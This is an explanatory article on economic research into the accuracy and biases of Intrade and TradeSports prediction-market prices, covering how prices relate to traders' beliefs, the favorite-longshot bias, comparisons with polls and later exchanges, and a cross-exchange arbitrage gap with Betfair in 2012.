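# Academic research on the accuracy and biases of Intrade and TradeSports prices

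## What did an Intrade price measure, and can it be read as a probability?

TradeSports and Intrade were online exchanges, based in Dublin, where people bet real money on future events. TradeSports dealt mostly in sport and the daily moves of stock indexes. Intrade, its sister site, specialised in politics until it closed in 2013. Both were prediction markets in which customers traded with one another at prices they set themselves, and the exchange took no side in the bets. Economists took an interest because the prices looked like continuously updated forecasts. For example, a price of 55 cents for a contract that paid $1 if George W. Bush was re-elected seemed to imply that he had a 55 percent chance. Much of the research on the two exchanges relies on this interpretation, including studies that try to measure how wars and elections affect share prices.

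### The exchanges and their contract

The standard product was a binary contract, which paid $10 if a stated event happened and nothing otherwise. The exchange divided the $10 into 100 points, so a quote of 55 points meant $5.50, or 55 cents for each dollar of payout. A customer who thought 55 was too high could sell the contract without owning it, which amounted to paying 45 cents for each dollar they would receive if the event didn't happen. Each side generally had to deposit its largest possible loss in advance.

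Traders bought and sold through an order book, a visible list of offers with their prices and quantities. A trade took place when somebody accepted an offer, much as on a stock exchange. *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (Tetlock 2008) puts the commission at no more than 4 cents per $10 contract, charged at each purchase or sale and again at expiry. Buying a contract and then selling it or holding it to expiry therefore cost at most 8 cents in commission, which is less than one point. That is 1.6 percent of the price of a contract at 50 points, but 40 percent of the price of a contract at 2 points, which costs only 20 cents.

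About 70 percent of TradeSports contracts concerned sport and 25 percent financial events. The remaining 5 percent or less covered politics, law, weather, entertainment and everything else, and included the contracts that made the exchange known to economists. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes one on whether Admiral John Poindexter, then head of a Pentagon research office, would be out of the job by the end of August 2003. Early trading implied a chance of about 40 percent. When reports of a coming resignation surfaced on July 31, the price jumped to around 80 within minutes, and it closed at 96 on the day Poindexter's resignation letter appeared. Turnover on a TradeSports event was typically hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with tens of thousands on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university exchange that capped each trader's position at $500.

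These contracts attracted researchers mainly because each one ended in a known payoff. Nobody observes the true value of a share, so tests of whether stock prices are right rely on indirect evidence. A TradeSports contract on a ball game was worth either $0 or $10 by the end of the day, and frequent games gave researchers many outcomes to compare with prices. Tetlock wrote a program that recorded the order books roughly every half hour from March 2003 to October 2006.

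### Calibration and the favorite-longshot bias

Prices are well calibrated if events priced at 70 cents happen about 70 percent of the time, which can be checked once enough contracts have finished. Well-calibrated prices can still carry little information. If home teams win 60 percent of their games, a market that prices every home team at 60 cents is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict which home teams will win. Such a market lacks what Tetlock calls resolution, the ability of prices to separate likely events from unlikely ones.

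The best-known failure of calibration is the favorite-longshot bias, in which unlikely events are priced too high and likely events too low. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, define it by returns, with bets on unlikely outcomes earning less on average than bets on likely ones. Both definitions describe the same error, but it has a much larger effect on percentage returns for longshots. If a contract trades at 5 cents and pays off 3 percent of the time, its buyers lose 40 percent of their money on average. The opposite side costs 95 cents, pays off 97 percent of the time and earns about 2 percent on average.

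Calibration compares prices with outcomes, but it doesn't show how a price relates to traders' opinions. A dispute over that relationship began in 2004.

### Manski's objection

The usual justification for reading a price as a probability was risk neutrality, the assumption that traders care only about their average winnings, not about risk. Wolfers and Zitzewitz relied on it in 2004, arguing that the sums at stake were too small for caution to matter much. If risk-neutral traders all believe an event has the same probability, the price must equal that probability, because they would all want to buy at any lower price and sell at any higher one. But traders who agree on the probability have little reason to bet against each other.

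In a 2004 working paper (published in 2006), Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, modeled a market in which risk-neutral traders disagree about an event's probability and all have the same fixed budget. Such traders expect to profit from any gap between the price and their own belief, so they bet their whole budget whenever there is one. *Prediction Markets in Theory and Practice* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) restates the model with a budget of $100. At a price of 66.7 cents, a buyer can afford 150 contracts, while a seller, who risks only 33.3 cents on each, can afford 300. Purchases and sales therefore balance only if there are two buyers for every seller.

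The general rule follows the same way. Let F(p) be the share of traders whose belief lies below the price p. They sell, and the rest buy. Each dollar of budget buys 1/p contracts or sells 1/(1 − p), so the market clears when

(1 − F(p)) / p = F(p) / (1 − p), which simplifies to p = 1 − F(p).

A price of 40 cents thus means that 40 percent of traders put the event's probability above 40 percent and the other 60 percent put it below, but it does not show how far above or below. The mean belief is lowest if the sellers all consider the event impossible and the buyers' beliefs are just above the price, which gives p × p = p². It is highest if the buyers are all certain the event will happen and the sellers' beliefs are just below the price, which gives p + (1 − p)p = 2p − p². Gjerstad (2004) calculates in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* that at 40 cents the mean belief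 could be anything from 0.16 to 0.64. The range is widest at 50 cents, from 0.25 to 0.75.

### The reply from log utility

The weak point in Manski's model is the fixed stake. People who think a price slightly wrong do not usually bet as much as people who think it absurd. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, let traders choose their stakes and assumed that they are risk averse, with log utility: doubling one's wealth brings the same satisfaction whether one starts from $100 or $10,000. A trader with wealth y and belief q, facing price p, picks the number of contracts x that maximises

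q log(y + x(1 − p)) + (1 − q) log(y − xp).

Setting the derivative to zero and solving for x gives

x = y(q − p) / (p(1 − p)).

A negative x means the trader sells. A trader with $1,000 who believes the event has a probability of 0.60 when the price is 50 cents buys 1,000 × 0.10 / 0.25 = 400 contracts, which cost $200 in total and pay $1 each if the event happens. Gamblers call this rule Kelly betting, and *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) derives the same market price by assuming that traders follow it.

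The result depends entirely on demand being proportional to the gap between belief and price. For the market to clear, traders' demands, x, must sum to zero. Every trader faces the same p(1 − p), so it drops out, leaving the sum of y(q − p) equal to zero, where y is wealth, q is belief and p is the price. If wealth is unrelated to belief, the price equals the mean belief, however beliefs are distributed. If the two are correlated, the price equals the wealth-weighted mean belief. Gjerstad independently proved the result for equal wealth weights in the same year as Wolfers and Zitzewitz's first draft.

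Weighting traders' opinions by wealth may make the price more or less accurate. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that good forecasters may grow rich by trading, in which case their opinions deserve the extra weight. But a partisan who made a fortune elsewhere gets the same weight without having earned it by forecasting.

Economists measure caution by the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for a risk-neutral trader, 1 for log utility and higher for more cautious traders. If equally rich traders have beliefs spread evenly from 0.6 to 1.0, their mean belief is 0.80, and with log utility the price is 80 cents. In Manski's model, F(p) = (p − 0.6)/0.4, and solving p = 1 − F(p) gives a price of 1/1.4, or about 71 cents. Someone who knew only that price and that Manski's model was correct could conclude only that the mean belief was between 0.51 and 0.92.

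The price falls short because betting against a favorite is cheap. At 80 cents, a dollar buys 1.25 contracts but covers the sale of 5. Traders with little fear of loss stake most of their money on one side or the other, so the doubters offer more contracts than the believers can afford, and the price drops toward 50 cents. Very cautious traders stake little, and their stakes depend on how far their log odds differ from the market's. A price of 80 cents implies odds of 4 to 1. A belief of 0.99 implies 99 to 1 and a belief of 0.61 about 1.6 to 1, so on the log scale the first is more than three times as far from the price as the second. Traders close to certainty therefore influence the price most, and with the same spread of beliefs, the price in the limit of extreme caution is about 84 cents. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022) finds a similar pattern when traders deal with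 an automated market maker instead of each other. If they have exponential utility, which also makes demand follow log odds, the price settles at the geometric mean of beliefs.

A 40-point spread in beliefs is a lot of disagreement. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz simulate beliefs spread over 10 points, the price usually stays within about a cent of the mean belief. The main exception is when traders are risk-neutral. The gap disappears when beliefs are symmetric around 50 percent and grows as they move toward 0 or 100 percent. Gjerstad finds gaps below 0.8 cents, using published estimates of risk aversion between 0.68 and 0.97 and a set of bell-shaped belief distributions.

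The reply seems right in practice, because Manski's outer bounds require traders to split into two peculiar groups, for instance 40 percent who are certain of the event and 60 percent who all put its probability just below the price. But Manski was right about the logic. *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) proves that log utility is the only utility function for which the price equals the mean belief whatever the distribution of beliefs. Reading a price as the mean belief therefore requires an assumption about the traders that cannot be checked from the price alone.

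He and Treich also find two ways for the link to fail that matter for political contracts:

- Traders may have a stake in the event itself. Take log-utility traders with $100 each, a mean belief of 0.50, and $10 to gain outside the market if a candidate wins. They sell the contract as insurance, and the price falls to 47.6 cents.
- In a contest with three or more candidates, disagreement about the others can move the price of a candidate on whom everyone agrees. Suppose two very similar, cautious traders (with exponential utility) both give candidate A one chance in three. One of them puts B at 0.13 and C at 0.53, and the other has those two reversed. He and Treich's formula then prices A at about 38 cents.

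### What traders and the public believed

Applying the theory requires data on beliefs, which exchanges do not collect. Wolfers and Zitzewitz first tried to infer beliefs using the 2004 presidential election. On its eve, the TradeSports contract on Bush's re-election stood at 55 cents, while polls found that about 62 percent of the public thought Bush more likely to win than John Kerry. These figures are compatible because someone who puts Bush's chance at only 52 percent still thinks he is more likely to win. Any distribution of beliefs that fits both figures must have 62 percent of beliefs above 0.5 and make supply equal demand at 55 cents. Wolfers and Zitzewitz solved for distributions that meet both conditions, trying three shapes and seven assumptions about how traders choose their stakes. The implied mean belief was between 0.54 and 0.59 in every case.

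That is reassuring about the Bush price, but it is a weak test of the theory because it assumes that traders thought like poll respondents and uses a price close to 50 cents, where all the models give nearly the same result. Even Manski's assumption of a fixed stake gives a mean of 0.57 to 0.59.

Their second, much richer source is Probability Football, a free online contest whose players stated a probability of victory for every game in a National Football League season. A player earned 100 − 400(w − q)² points, where q is the stated probability and w is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An answer of 50 percent always scored zero, while a certain answer scored 100 if right and −300 if wrong. Under this rule, players maximized their expected score by stating their true beliefs. From 2000 to 2003, about 1,320 players per game supplied 1.4 million probabilities. Wolfers and Zitzewitz dropped the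 40 percent or so of players who answered 0 or 1 for at least a tenth of their games, a losing strategy that probably did not reflect real beliefs. They then compared the remaining answers with real-money prices on the same games.

Prices were close to the contest players' mean belief. Where the two differed, the price was further from 50 cents, the opposite of what Manski's model predicts. A risk-aversion coefficient of about 5 fit the data best. A separate comparison of option prices with a consumer survey on the chance of a 10 percent rise in the stock market pointed to a coefficient of 1 or 2. Wolfers and Zitzewitz call these estimates merely suggestive. They also warrant caution because the contest players were not the traders. If the traders knew more about football, their prices would be further from 50 cents than the average fan's guess even without risk aversion. *Crowds Believe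 in You* (2026) cites a large forecasting tournament in which market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the participants' stated probabilities, so a gap between the two may mean that the price is the better estimate.

The estimates are also hard to reconcile with one explanation of the favorite-longshot bias. Gjerstad noticed that traders less risk-averse than log utility implies would produce the bias without misjudging anything, because their prices lean toward 50 cents. A paper by He and Treich derived the exact condition for symmetric beliefs. The bias arises if and only if traders' absolute prudence (−u‴/u″, where u is the utility function) is more than twice their absolute risk aversion (−u″/u′). In the standard family of utility functions, that means a risk-aversion coefficient below 1. Coefficients of 1 to 5 imply either no bias or the reverse bias. If prices on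 the exchanges did show the usual bias, disagreement among traders with coefficients in that range cannot be the cause.

Laboratory experiments can measure traders' beliefs and caution, which the field studies could not. Mantovani and Filippin, in *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?* (2026), put 440 participants into markets of eleven. Each market traded a contract on whether most of the marbles in a hidden urn were blue, and each trader received a private clue. Based on the clues, the average belief should have been 29, 41, 59 or 71 percent, depending on the urn. In a continuous double auction, the format TradeSports used, closing prices did not differ significantly from those averages. In a call auction, where all orders clear at once at a single price, prices stayed too close to 50.

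So far this favours Wolfers and Zitzewitz. But the experimenters had also sorted participants into more and less cautious markets, with average coefficients of 1.41 and 0.23. Theory predicted that prices in the two groups would differ by about 15 points for the most informative urns, but they found no significant difference. The test could have missed a small difference, but hardly one that large. So the price tracked the average belief in the kind of market where it was expected to, but apparently not for the reason given in the models. Participants also moved their beliefs toward the price as they traded, and on average ended up further from the truth than when they started.

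### A correct average of mistaken beliefs

Even if a price matches what traders think, the traders may be wrong. In the models of Manski, Gjerstad, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz, traders' beliefs are given and need not match the real chance of the event.

*A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (2017) sets out conditions under which the problem goes away. If each trader's belief is an independent, noisy estimate centred on the truth, the error in the price shrinks with the square root of the number of traders, so a hundred times as many traders means about a tenth of the error. But traders who read the same news are unlikely to have independent beliefs. On election day in 2004, early exit polls that pointed to a Kerry victory leaked at around 3 p.m., and the TradeSports price on Bush fell at once. The polls were misleading, so more traders reading them would not have reduced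 the error, and the price reversed sharply only as the votes came in.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) shows that an unrepresentative group of traders distorts the price only to the extent that participation is correlated with beliefs. A market full of Republicans can price an election correctly if they do not overrate their own candidate's chances.

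A price can be wrong even when traders interpret news correctly. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen (2015), whose work He and Treich summarise, study traders who start with different opinions and then see the same public information. Suppose two equally rich traders with log utility start with beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8, so that a contract would trade at 50 cents, and the true chance is 50 percent. Before they trade, news arrives that is four times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the true chance rises to 80 percent, the first trader's belief rises to 0.5, and the second's rises to 0.94. The price equals their mean belief, which is only 72 cents, so the favorite is underpriced by 8 cents. Bad news of the same strength would leave the longshot overpriced by 8 cents. The favorite-longshot bias can therefore appear even under log utility, which makes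 the price equal the mean belief, and only comparing prices with outcomes can detect it.

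## How accurate were the prices, and where were they biased?

TradeSports prices on events that ended the same day were calibrated to within a cent or two. Intrade prices on events months away were much less reliable, especially in politics. The error was usually the favorite-longshot bias. Researchers mostly agree on where this bias was large, but agree less about its cause.

### First comparisons

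Some of the earliest evidence came from TradeSports contracts on the range in which the S&P 500 share index would end 2003. In their 2004 survey, Wolfers and Zitzewitz used the prices of index options traded in Chicago to estimate what each contract should have cost on July 23, 2003, when the index stood at 985. By this method, a contract on a finish below 600, a fall of almost 40 percent, was worth about 1 point. Buyers on TradeSports were offering 5 points for it and sellers were asking 8. Contracts on finishes in the middle of the range were very slightly too cheap. The price differences allowed a small arbitrage profit for most of that summer and reappeared in 2004. Contracts on oil, gold and exchange rates showed a similar pattern.

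This test compares prices in one market with prices in another rather than with actual outcomes. But option prices probably also overstate the chance of extreme moves, so the true value of the "below 600" contract may have been even lower than 1 point.

Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers, Pennock and Galebach (2004) compared TradeSports with a play-money exchange over the 2003 National Football League season. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that the two were about equally accurate, and that both beat all but a dozen of 3,000 entrants in an online forecasting contest. Play money may work well because traders can amass it only by forecasting well. But the two kinds of exchange did not always agree. In August 2003, real-money traders gave George W. Bush a 67 percent chance of re-election, while traders on the play-money exchange NewsFutures gave him an even chance.

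### One-day contracts on TradeSports

Tetlock looked for bias in 35,089 one-day contracts on sports and 11,581 on the daily level of stock indexes, using his half-hourly records of the order books. He sorted his observations into five 20-point price bands and subtracted each price from the contract's final payoff. If the prices were perfectly calibrated, the average difference in every band would be zero.

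Prices were not far off. Sports contracts priced below 20 points were overpriced by 1.65 points on average, and those at 80 or above were underpriced by 1.73. Tetlock measured the overall bias by subtracting the average return on contracts priced below 40 points from the average return on those at 40 or above. The difference was 1.78 points for sports, 2.47 for stock indexes and 1.24 for the two pooled.

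That left traders little opportunity to profit. Buying sports favorites and selling sports longshots would have earned about 0.9 points per contract at Tetlock's prices, which are halfway between the best offers to buy and sell. But accepting an existing offer cost about 1 point relative to the halfway price, plus up to 0.8 points in commission.

The bias was no smaller where trading was cheap, even though correcting a wrong price costs less there. Among sports contracts, it was 3.70 points when the gap between the best buy and sell offers was 1 point or less, and 2.89 points when the gap exceeded 5 points. For index contracts, the figures were 6.11 and 3.58. The estimates for the narrowest gaps are imprecise (the 6.11 rests on only 839 observations), so they don't show that liquidity makes calibration worse. Liquid contracts also didn't look better calibrated when liquidity was measured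 by trading volume or order book depth.

Prices in liquid markets also tended to be closer to 50 points, where they are least informative about the outcome. To test whether liquidity was the cause, Tetlock used changes in liquidity caused by unrelated events, such as a busy night of basketball that drew traders away from index contracts. He estimated that an index contract priced at 75 points with a 2-point gap between bid and ask prices would have been priced at 83 with a 4-point gap. In sports, the effect was significant for only one of his three measures of liquidity.

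His explanation is that people fail to withdraw their offers from the order book when news arrives. Suppose a trader offers to buy a team's contract at 60 points and stops watching the game. The other team scores, the contract is now worth 50, and a faster trader sells it to the first for 60. The price cannot fall until such offers are used up. During games, when trades came in quick succession, traders who accepted standing offers gained 1.10 points per contract at the expense of those who had posted them. Before games, the traders who posted offers gained at the expense of those who accepted them.

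Standing offers also made it harder for traders to correct the favorite-longshot bias. During games, customers who accepted offers tended to sell longshots and buy favorites, which should have made prices more accurate. Those whose offers they accepted were buying overpriced longshots, apparently without intending to favor them. This helps explain how the bias lasted in busy markets, but not how it arose.

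*No NFL Bettor Bias at Tradesports?* (2008), by Philip O'Connor and Feng Zhou, found a different error in 1,587 point-spread football contracts from the 2005–06 season. These contracts pay if a team beats a stated margin, so a contract on a strong team can be cheap if the margin is large enough. Prices showed no favorite-longshot bias, but they understated the favored team's chances by about 10 percent at all odds. One good year for favored teams could account for the result, because a season has fewer than 300 games and contracts on the same game tend to win or lose together.

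### Long-running contracts on Intrade

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, studied 512,612 transactions from 1,787 Intrade markets that opened between August 2002 and February 2007 and ran for about a month or longer. Many of these markets depended on one another (only one candidate can win a nomination, for example), so they grouped the markets into 597 separate competitions. They drew ten transactions at random from each competition to keep the presidential race from dominating the results, then estimated how often events at each price happened.

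| Price | All markets | Political markets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| 80 cents | 87.4% | 92.8% |

Non-political markets were only slightly miscalibrated. In both political and non-political markets, the bias was larger when a contract had more than 100 days to run, and prices were reasonably accurate close to expiry. Trading volume made no significant difference, in line with Tetlock's result.

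Page and Clemen explain the effect of time by the cost of waiting. A trader's stake is locked up until the contract ends, and Intrade paid interest only on balances above $20,000. They add this cost to Manski's model of risk-neutral traders with fixed budgets. Let b be the payoff a trader requires at expiry for each dollar staked today. At price p, a trader with belief q stays out of the market if

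1 − b(1 − p) < q < bp.

At a price of 80 cents with b = 1.1, a buyer stakes 80 cents and needs an expected payoff of at least 88 cents, so only people who put the chance above 0.88 buy. A seller stakes 20 cents and needs at least 22, so only people who put the chance below 0.78 sell. Everyone between 0.78 and 0.88 stays out. That range extends 8 points above the price but only 2 below it, so it keeps out more buyers than sellers and the price falls toward 50 cents. At a price of 20 cents, the range keeps out more sellers than buyers and the price rises.

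The argument requires that traders' beliefs not be bunched just below the price of a favorite. Any symmetric, single-peaked distribution of beliefs meets this condition. The argument does not require traders to be risk neutral. Page and Clemen simulated markets of 10,000 traders with log utility, who would set the price equal to their mean belief if there were no waiting costs, and found that waiting costs pulled these prices toward 50 cents too.

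Page and Clemen tested whether traders could have profited from this bias. They split their markets by opening date and tried two rules on the later half. Buying everything above 50 cents and selling everything below it returned 9.55 percent on average. A more elaborate rule, fitted to the earlier half, returned 5.25 percent. A discount rate of 25 percent eliminates the first gain, and a rate of 15 percent eliminates the second. Those rates are high for a saver, but perhaps not for a good trader. A trader who makes 2 percent per bet and can place five bets in the time one long-running contract takes gives up more than 10 percent by waiting.

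The model fails at extreme prices. With b = 1.1, nobody should pay more than about 91 cents for a dollar that arrives at expiry, and the distortion should be worst near 0 and 100 cents. But people traded at these extreme prices a year or more before expiry, and the calibration curve bends back toward accuracy at both ends. Page and Clemen suggest that the remaining traders may have enjoyed the gamble or wanted to influence the price. The delay in payment also doesn't explain why prices were less accurate for politics than for sport. Page and Clemen raise manipulation as one possible reason.

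### Do the two sets of results conflict?

In Page and Clemen's data, the bias grows with time to expiry. Tetlock's contracts lasted a day, while Page and Clemen's lasted 205 days on average. The mispriced S&P 500 contracts of July 2003 still had five months to run.

But the small bias in one-day contracts needs another explanation, because locking up money for a few hours costs almost nothing. The two traditional explanations come from racetrack betting. Bettors may enjoy risk and pay extra for a small chance of a large win, or they may misjudge probabilities, treating a 2 percent chance as if it were 4 percent. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) tested these explanations against each other using data from horse races. That evidence does not settle the question for TradeSports, because its customers could sell longshots and racetrack bettors normally cannot.

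A more specific misperception is consistent with the prices of the S&P 500 contracts. Craig Fox and Clemen, whose research Page and Clemen summarize, found that people start by giving each listed outcome an equal chance and then adjust too little. TradeSports listed eight ranges for the index, so equal chances would make each contract worth 12.5 points. Traders who adjusted too little from there would overpay for the extreme ranges.

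### Correcting the prices before comparing them with polls

Forecasters can remove a predictable bias, which matters for the long-running argument over whether markets predict elections better than polls. Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien argued in 2008 that polls did better than market prices once the polls were corrected for known faults, such as the tendency of early leads to shrink. Rothschild (2009), in *Forecasting Elections*, replied that a fair comparison should correct the prices as well.

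He used a formula that Andrew Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz had estimated from presidential markets between 1880 and 2004:

probability = Φ(1.64 × Φ⁻¹(price)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 80 cents into 92 percent and 20 cents into 8 percent, close to what Page and Clemen later found for political contracts.

Rothschild's test covered 50 state-level presidential races and 24 Senate races over the last 130 days of the 2008 campaign. He scored each forecast by the squared difference between 1 and the probability it gave the eventual winner. Counting correct calls would not have separated the methods, since by election eve they all had nearly every winner right. Raw Intrade prices did slightly worse on average than FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's poll-based forecasting site. Corrected prices did better than FiveThirtyEight, and their lead was statistically significant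 in the presidential races until mid-September but not in the Senate races.

Intrade prices also contained information that the polls lacked. When Rothschild combined the two forecasts statistically, adding the prices improved on the polls alone in nearly every comparison. In most comparisons, he could not rule out that the polls added nothing to the prices. Both forecasts could still be badly wrong. Two days before Lehman Brothers collapsed, FiveThirtyEight and the corrected Intrade price each gave Barack Obama less than a 10 percent chance in North Carolina, which he won.

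The multiplier that best fit the 2008 results was 2.72 rather than 1.64, and it would turn a price of 80 cents into a probability of 99 percent. Using it for other elections would be unwise, because almost every uncertain race in 2008 broke toward the Democrat or the nonincumbent, so the 74 races were far from independent. The same problem weakens Rothschild's ranking of markets and polls, although he took his correction from earlier elections.

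### The same tests on Kalshi and Polymarket

Intrade's successors provide far more data. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) examined 46,282 contracts on Kalshi, a federally licensed American exchange, from its opening in 2021 to April 2025. They used prices from the last ten days of trading. Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost more than 60 percent of their money, while buyers of contracts costing more than 50 cents made a small profit. The errors were modest in cents, since the main regression implies that a 5-cent contract was overpriced by about 1.6 cents and a 95-cent contract underpriced by about 1.5 cents. Tetlock found much the same on TradeSports two decades earlier.

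The bias appeared at every level of trading volume and was about as strong in closing prices as in prices ten days earlier. Page and Clemen found no clear bias near expiry, but their sample of 597 competitions was too small to reliably detect an error of 1.5 cents. Bürgi and colleagues also cite Page's 2012 study of Intrade sports contracts, which found that prices for losing teams were too high during the last 15 minutes, a pattern that waiting costs cannot explain.

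Tetlock's explanation based on standing offers doesn't fit the Kalshi results well either. During games on TradeSports, the people who accepted offers sold longshots, but on Kalshi such traders bought most of the cheapest contracts. They lost an average of 31 percent per contract on Kalshi, compared with 10 percent for the people who posted offers.

Bürgi and colleagues could reproduce the Kalshi losses in their model only by assuming that traders overestimate small probabilities. A mild error was enough. In their preferred version, traders on average believe that an event with a 10 percent chance has a 13.6 percent chance. With disagreement among traders but no such error, the model predicted that people who posted offers would earn their best returns on cheap contracts, where they actually lost money. This is better evidence for misperception on an exchange than anything from the racetrack,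 though the model assumes that everybody stakes the same amount.

Longer horizons bring back the larger errors. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, a blockchain-based exchange, up to the end of 2025. Le estimates a slope b for each subject and time to expiry, and converts a price p into a probability by

p^b / (p^b + (1 − p)^b).

A slope of 1 means the price needs no correction, and a slope above 1 means favorites are too cheap. Applied to a price of 80 cents, Le's slopes for Kalshi give these probabilities:

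| Subject | 3–6 hours before expiry | 1–2 days | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 86% | 89% | 93% | 92% |
| Sports | 78% | 82% | 85% | 92% |
| Finance | 81% | 76% | 88% | 84% |
| Weather | 74% | 79% | 84% | 87% |

The long-horizon figures for politics closely match Page and Clemen's 92.8 percent. Polymarket's prices on political markets are also biased, but less so, and its average slope implies an 86 percent chance for a contract priced at 80 cents. Le suggests that confident partisans on opposite sides offset each other and keep the price near 50 cents, which is similar to Manski's mechanism. This is a guess, because the data don't identify traders.

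Bürgi and colleagues studied the same exchange but found no significant tendency for the error in political prices to rise with the price. This is probably mainly because they take one price per contract per day, while Le counts individual trades, which gives a few enormous election markets much of the weight. On Kalshi, political trades of more than 100 contracts had a slope of 1.74, compared with 1.19 for trades of a single contract. Contracts on the Electoral College showed some of the strongest bias, but many of them must have depended on the same night in November 2024, so even millions of trades in those contracts would be evidence from only one election. Le's estimate describes the prices at which most money changed hands, and may be a poor guide to a typical political contract.

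Weather contracts show the opposite bias shortly before expiry. Qiu and Qiu's *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) found that in daily temperature markets, longshots were overpriced well before expiry, but favorites were overpriced in the last 1 to 12 hours, by nearly ten times as much. Le's results for Kalshi are similar and suggest that traders overreact to the latest forecast. For a weather contract priced at 80 cents a few hours before expiry, the correction Rothschild used for elections would give a probability of 92 percent, while Le estimates 74 percent.

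## Why did the same bet cost different amounts on Intrade and Betfair?

*The extent of price misalignment in prediction markets* (Rothschild and Pennock, 2014) opens with prices from 4 p.m. Eastern time on October 3, 2012. A contract that paid $1 if Mitt Romney won the presidential election cost 19.6 cents on Betfair, a much larger exchange based in London, while buyers on Intrade were offering 29.8 cents for the same contract. This is a problem for reading prices as probabilities, because Romney's chance of winning can't have been both 20 and 30 percent. The favorite-longshot bias doesn't explain the gap, since it should have raised Romney's price on both exchanges.

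### What the gap was worth

A trader could buy the contract on Betfair, sell it on Intrade and make 10.2 cents whoever won.

| | Romney wins | Obama wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bought on Betfair at 19.6 cents | +80.4 | −19.6 |
| Sold on Intrade at 29.8 cents | −70.2 | +29.8 |
| Total | +10.2 | +10.2 |

The trade required deposits of 19.6 cents on Betfair and 70.2 cents on Intrade, or 89.8 cents in total. A profit of 10.2 cents on that amount is a return of 11.4 percent in just under five weeks, before costs.

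Betfair charged small customers 5 percent of their winnings and its largest customers 2 percent. In this example, a small customer would pay about 4 cents if Romney won and nothing if Obama won. By 2012, Intrade charged $5 a month instead of a commission on each contract. Interest rates were so low that tying up the money cost at most about 1 percent. Rothschild and Pennock estimated the total of fees and lost interest at about 3 percent for a contract priced near 50 cents, and at most about 6 percent. Even at 6 percent, the Romney trade would make a profit of about 4 cents.

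Because Intrade accounts were in dollars and Betfair accounts in pounds, a small trader also had to pay for conversion and accept the risk that the exchange rate would move. Large investors could insure against that risk cheaply.

Rothschild and Pennock compared Obama contract prices once a day throughout 2012. On all but two days, both at the start of the year, somebody on Betfair was offering more for an Obama contract than it cost on Intrade. The differences went back to March 2011. From August 14 to Election Day, the gap exceeded 5 points on 64 of 85 days, and it peaked at more than 23 points at 8:05 p.m. on election night. The gap grew as the election approached, which is odd because a shorter wait makes arbitrage cheaper and safer.

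### A trial with real money

Because listed prices can be out of date and offers can vanish before anyone accepts them, Rothschild and Pennock tested the price gaps by making real trades. They found two sets of matching contracts with gaps large enough to cover the costs. On each of eight days, they chose at random which set to trade and when, and they recorded the order books every two minutes whether or not they were trading. They bought equal amounts on both sides, first bidding a tenth of a cent above the best existing bid and then raising their bid until they had all the contracts they wanted.

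They staked $3,686 and earned 6.38 percent over three months, after transaction costs. They also found sellers who did not appear in the order book. On six of the eight occasions there was room for a price between the best offers to buy and sell, and on four of those six someone sold to them below the lowest listed price. Twice they bought more contracts than the order book showed at that price, and within minutes the same number was on offer again.

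Rothschild and Pennock call this hidden supply and demand the shadow order book. It comes from people and programs that wait for a good offer instead of posting their own. By waiting, they avoid the losses that Tetlock found among traders who left offers standing during games.

Accepting every profitable offer visible on a given day in late fall would have earned between $1,000 and $5,000. Rothschild and Pennock estimate that a patient trader could have made $150 to $200 a day for about 100 days, or $15,000 to $20,000. This estimate relies heavily on a single trade of $1,841.80, which earned $135.51 and had no lasting effect on the gap. The trial showed that a few thousand dollars could not close the gap, but it did not show how much money would have been needed.

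### Contradictory prices within Intrade

Some prices on Intrade were also inconsistent with each other, although traders there needed only one account and one currency. Several times in the week before the New Hampshire primary of January 10, 2012, a trader could sell one contract on each candidate to finish second for more than $1 in total. Only one candidate could finish second, so the seller would owe at most $1. The highest total was $1.082, which guaranteed a profit of 8.2 cents.

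Just after the polls closed, the error went the other way. In the market on second place, the price of Jon Huntsman, who finished third, plunged, but the price of Ron Paul, who finished second, did not rise enough to offset the drop. For a few minutes, a trader could buy a contract on every candidate for a total of 59.1 cents and be certain to receive $1. Rothschild and Pennock think traders were busy with the contracts on who would win and neglected those on second place.

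Intrade's main presidential market attracted traders who specialised in exploiting pricing errors. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, describe an account that traded almost 4 million contracts on all 22 listed outcomes, usually offsetting a trade within the same second. It made $61,871 and never had more than $9,877 at risk. It could trade on this scale because Intrade considered a customer's sales together when setting the deposit. Somebody who had sold both Obama and Romney could lose on only one of them, so they had to deposit little or nothing. Intrade and Betfair had no such arrangement with each other, so anyone who wanted to profit from the price gap between them had to deposit close to a dollar for every dollar of payout.

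### Why arbitrage did not close the gap

The price gap may have persisted because a one-time profit of perhaps $20,000 was too small to interest investment funds. A fund could have made the trade more cheaply than small traders, who paid the highest fees, ran the currency risk and had to learn two unfamiliar trading systems. Ignorance of the gap is unlikely to explain why it persisted in the last month of the campaign. Rothschild and Pennock presented their findings at a National Bureau of Economic Research meeting in October 2012, and economists and journalists publicised the gap weeks before it peaked.

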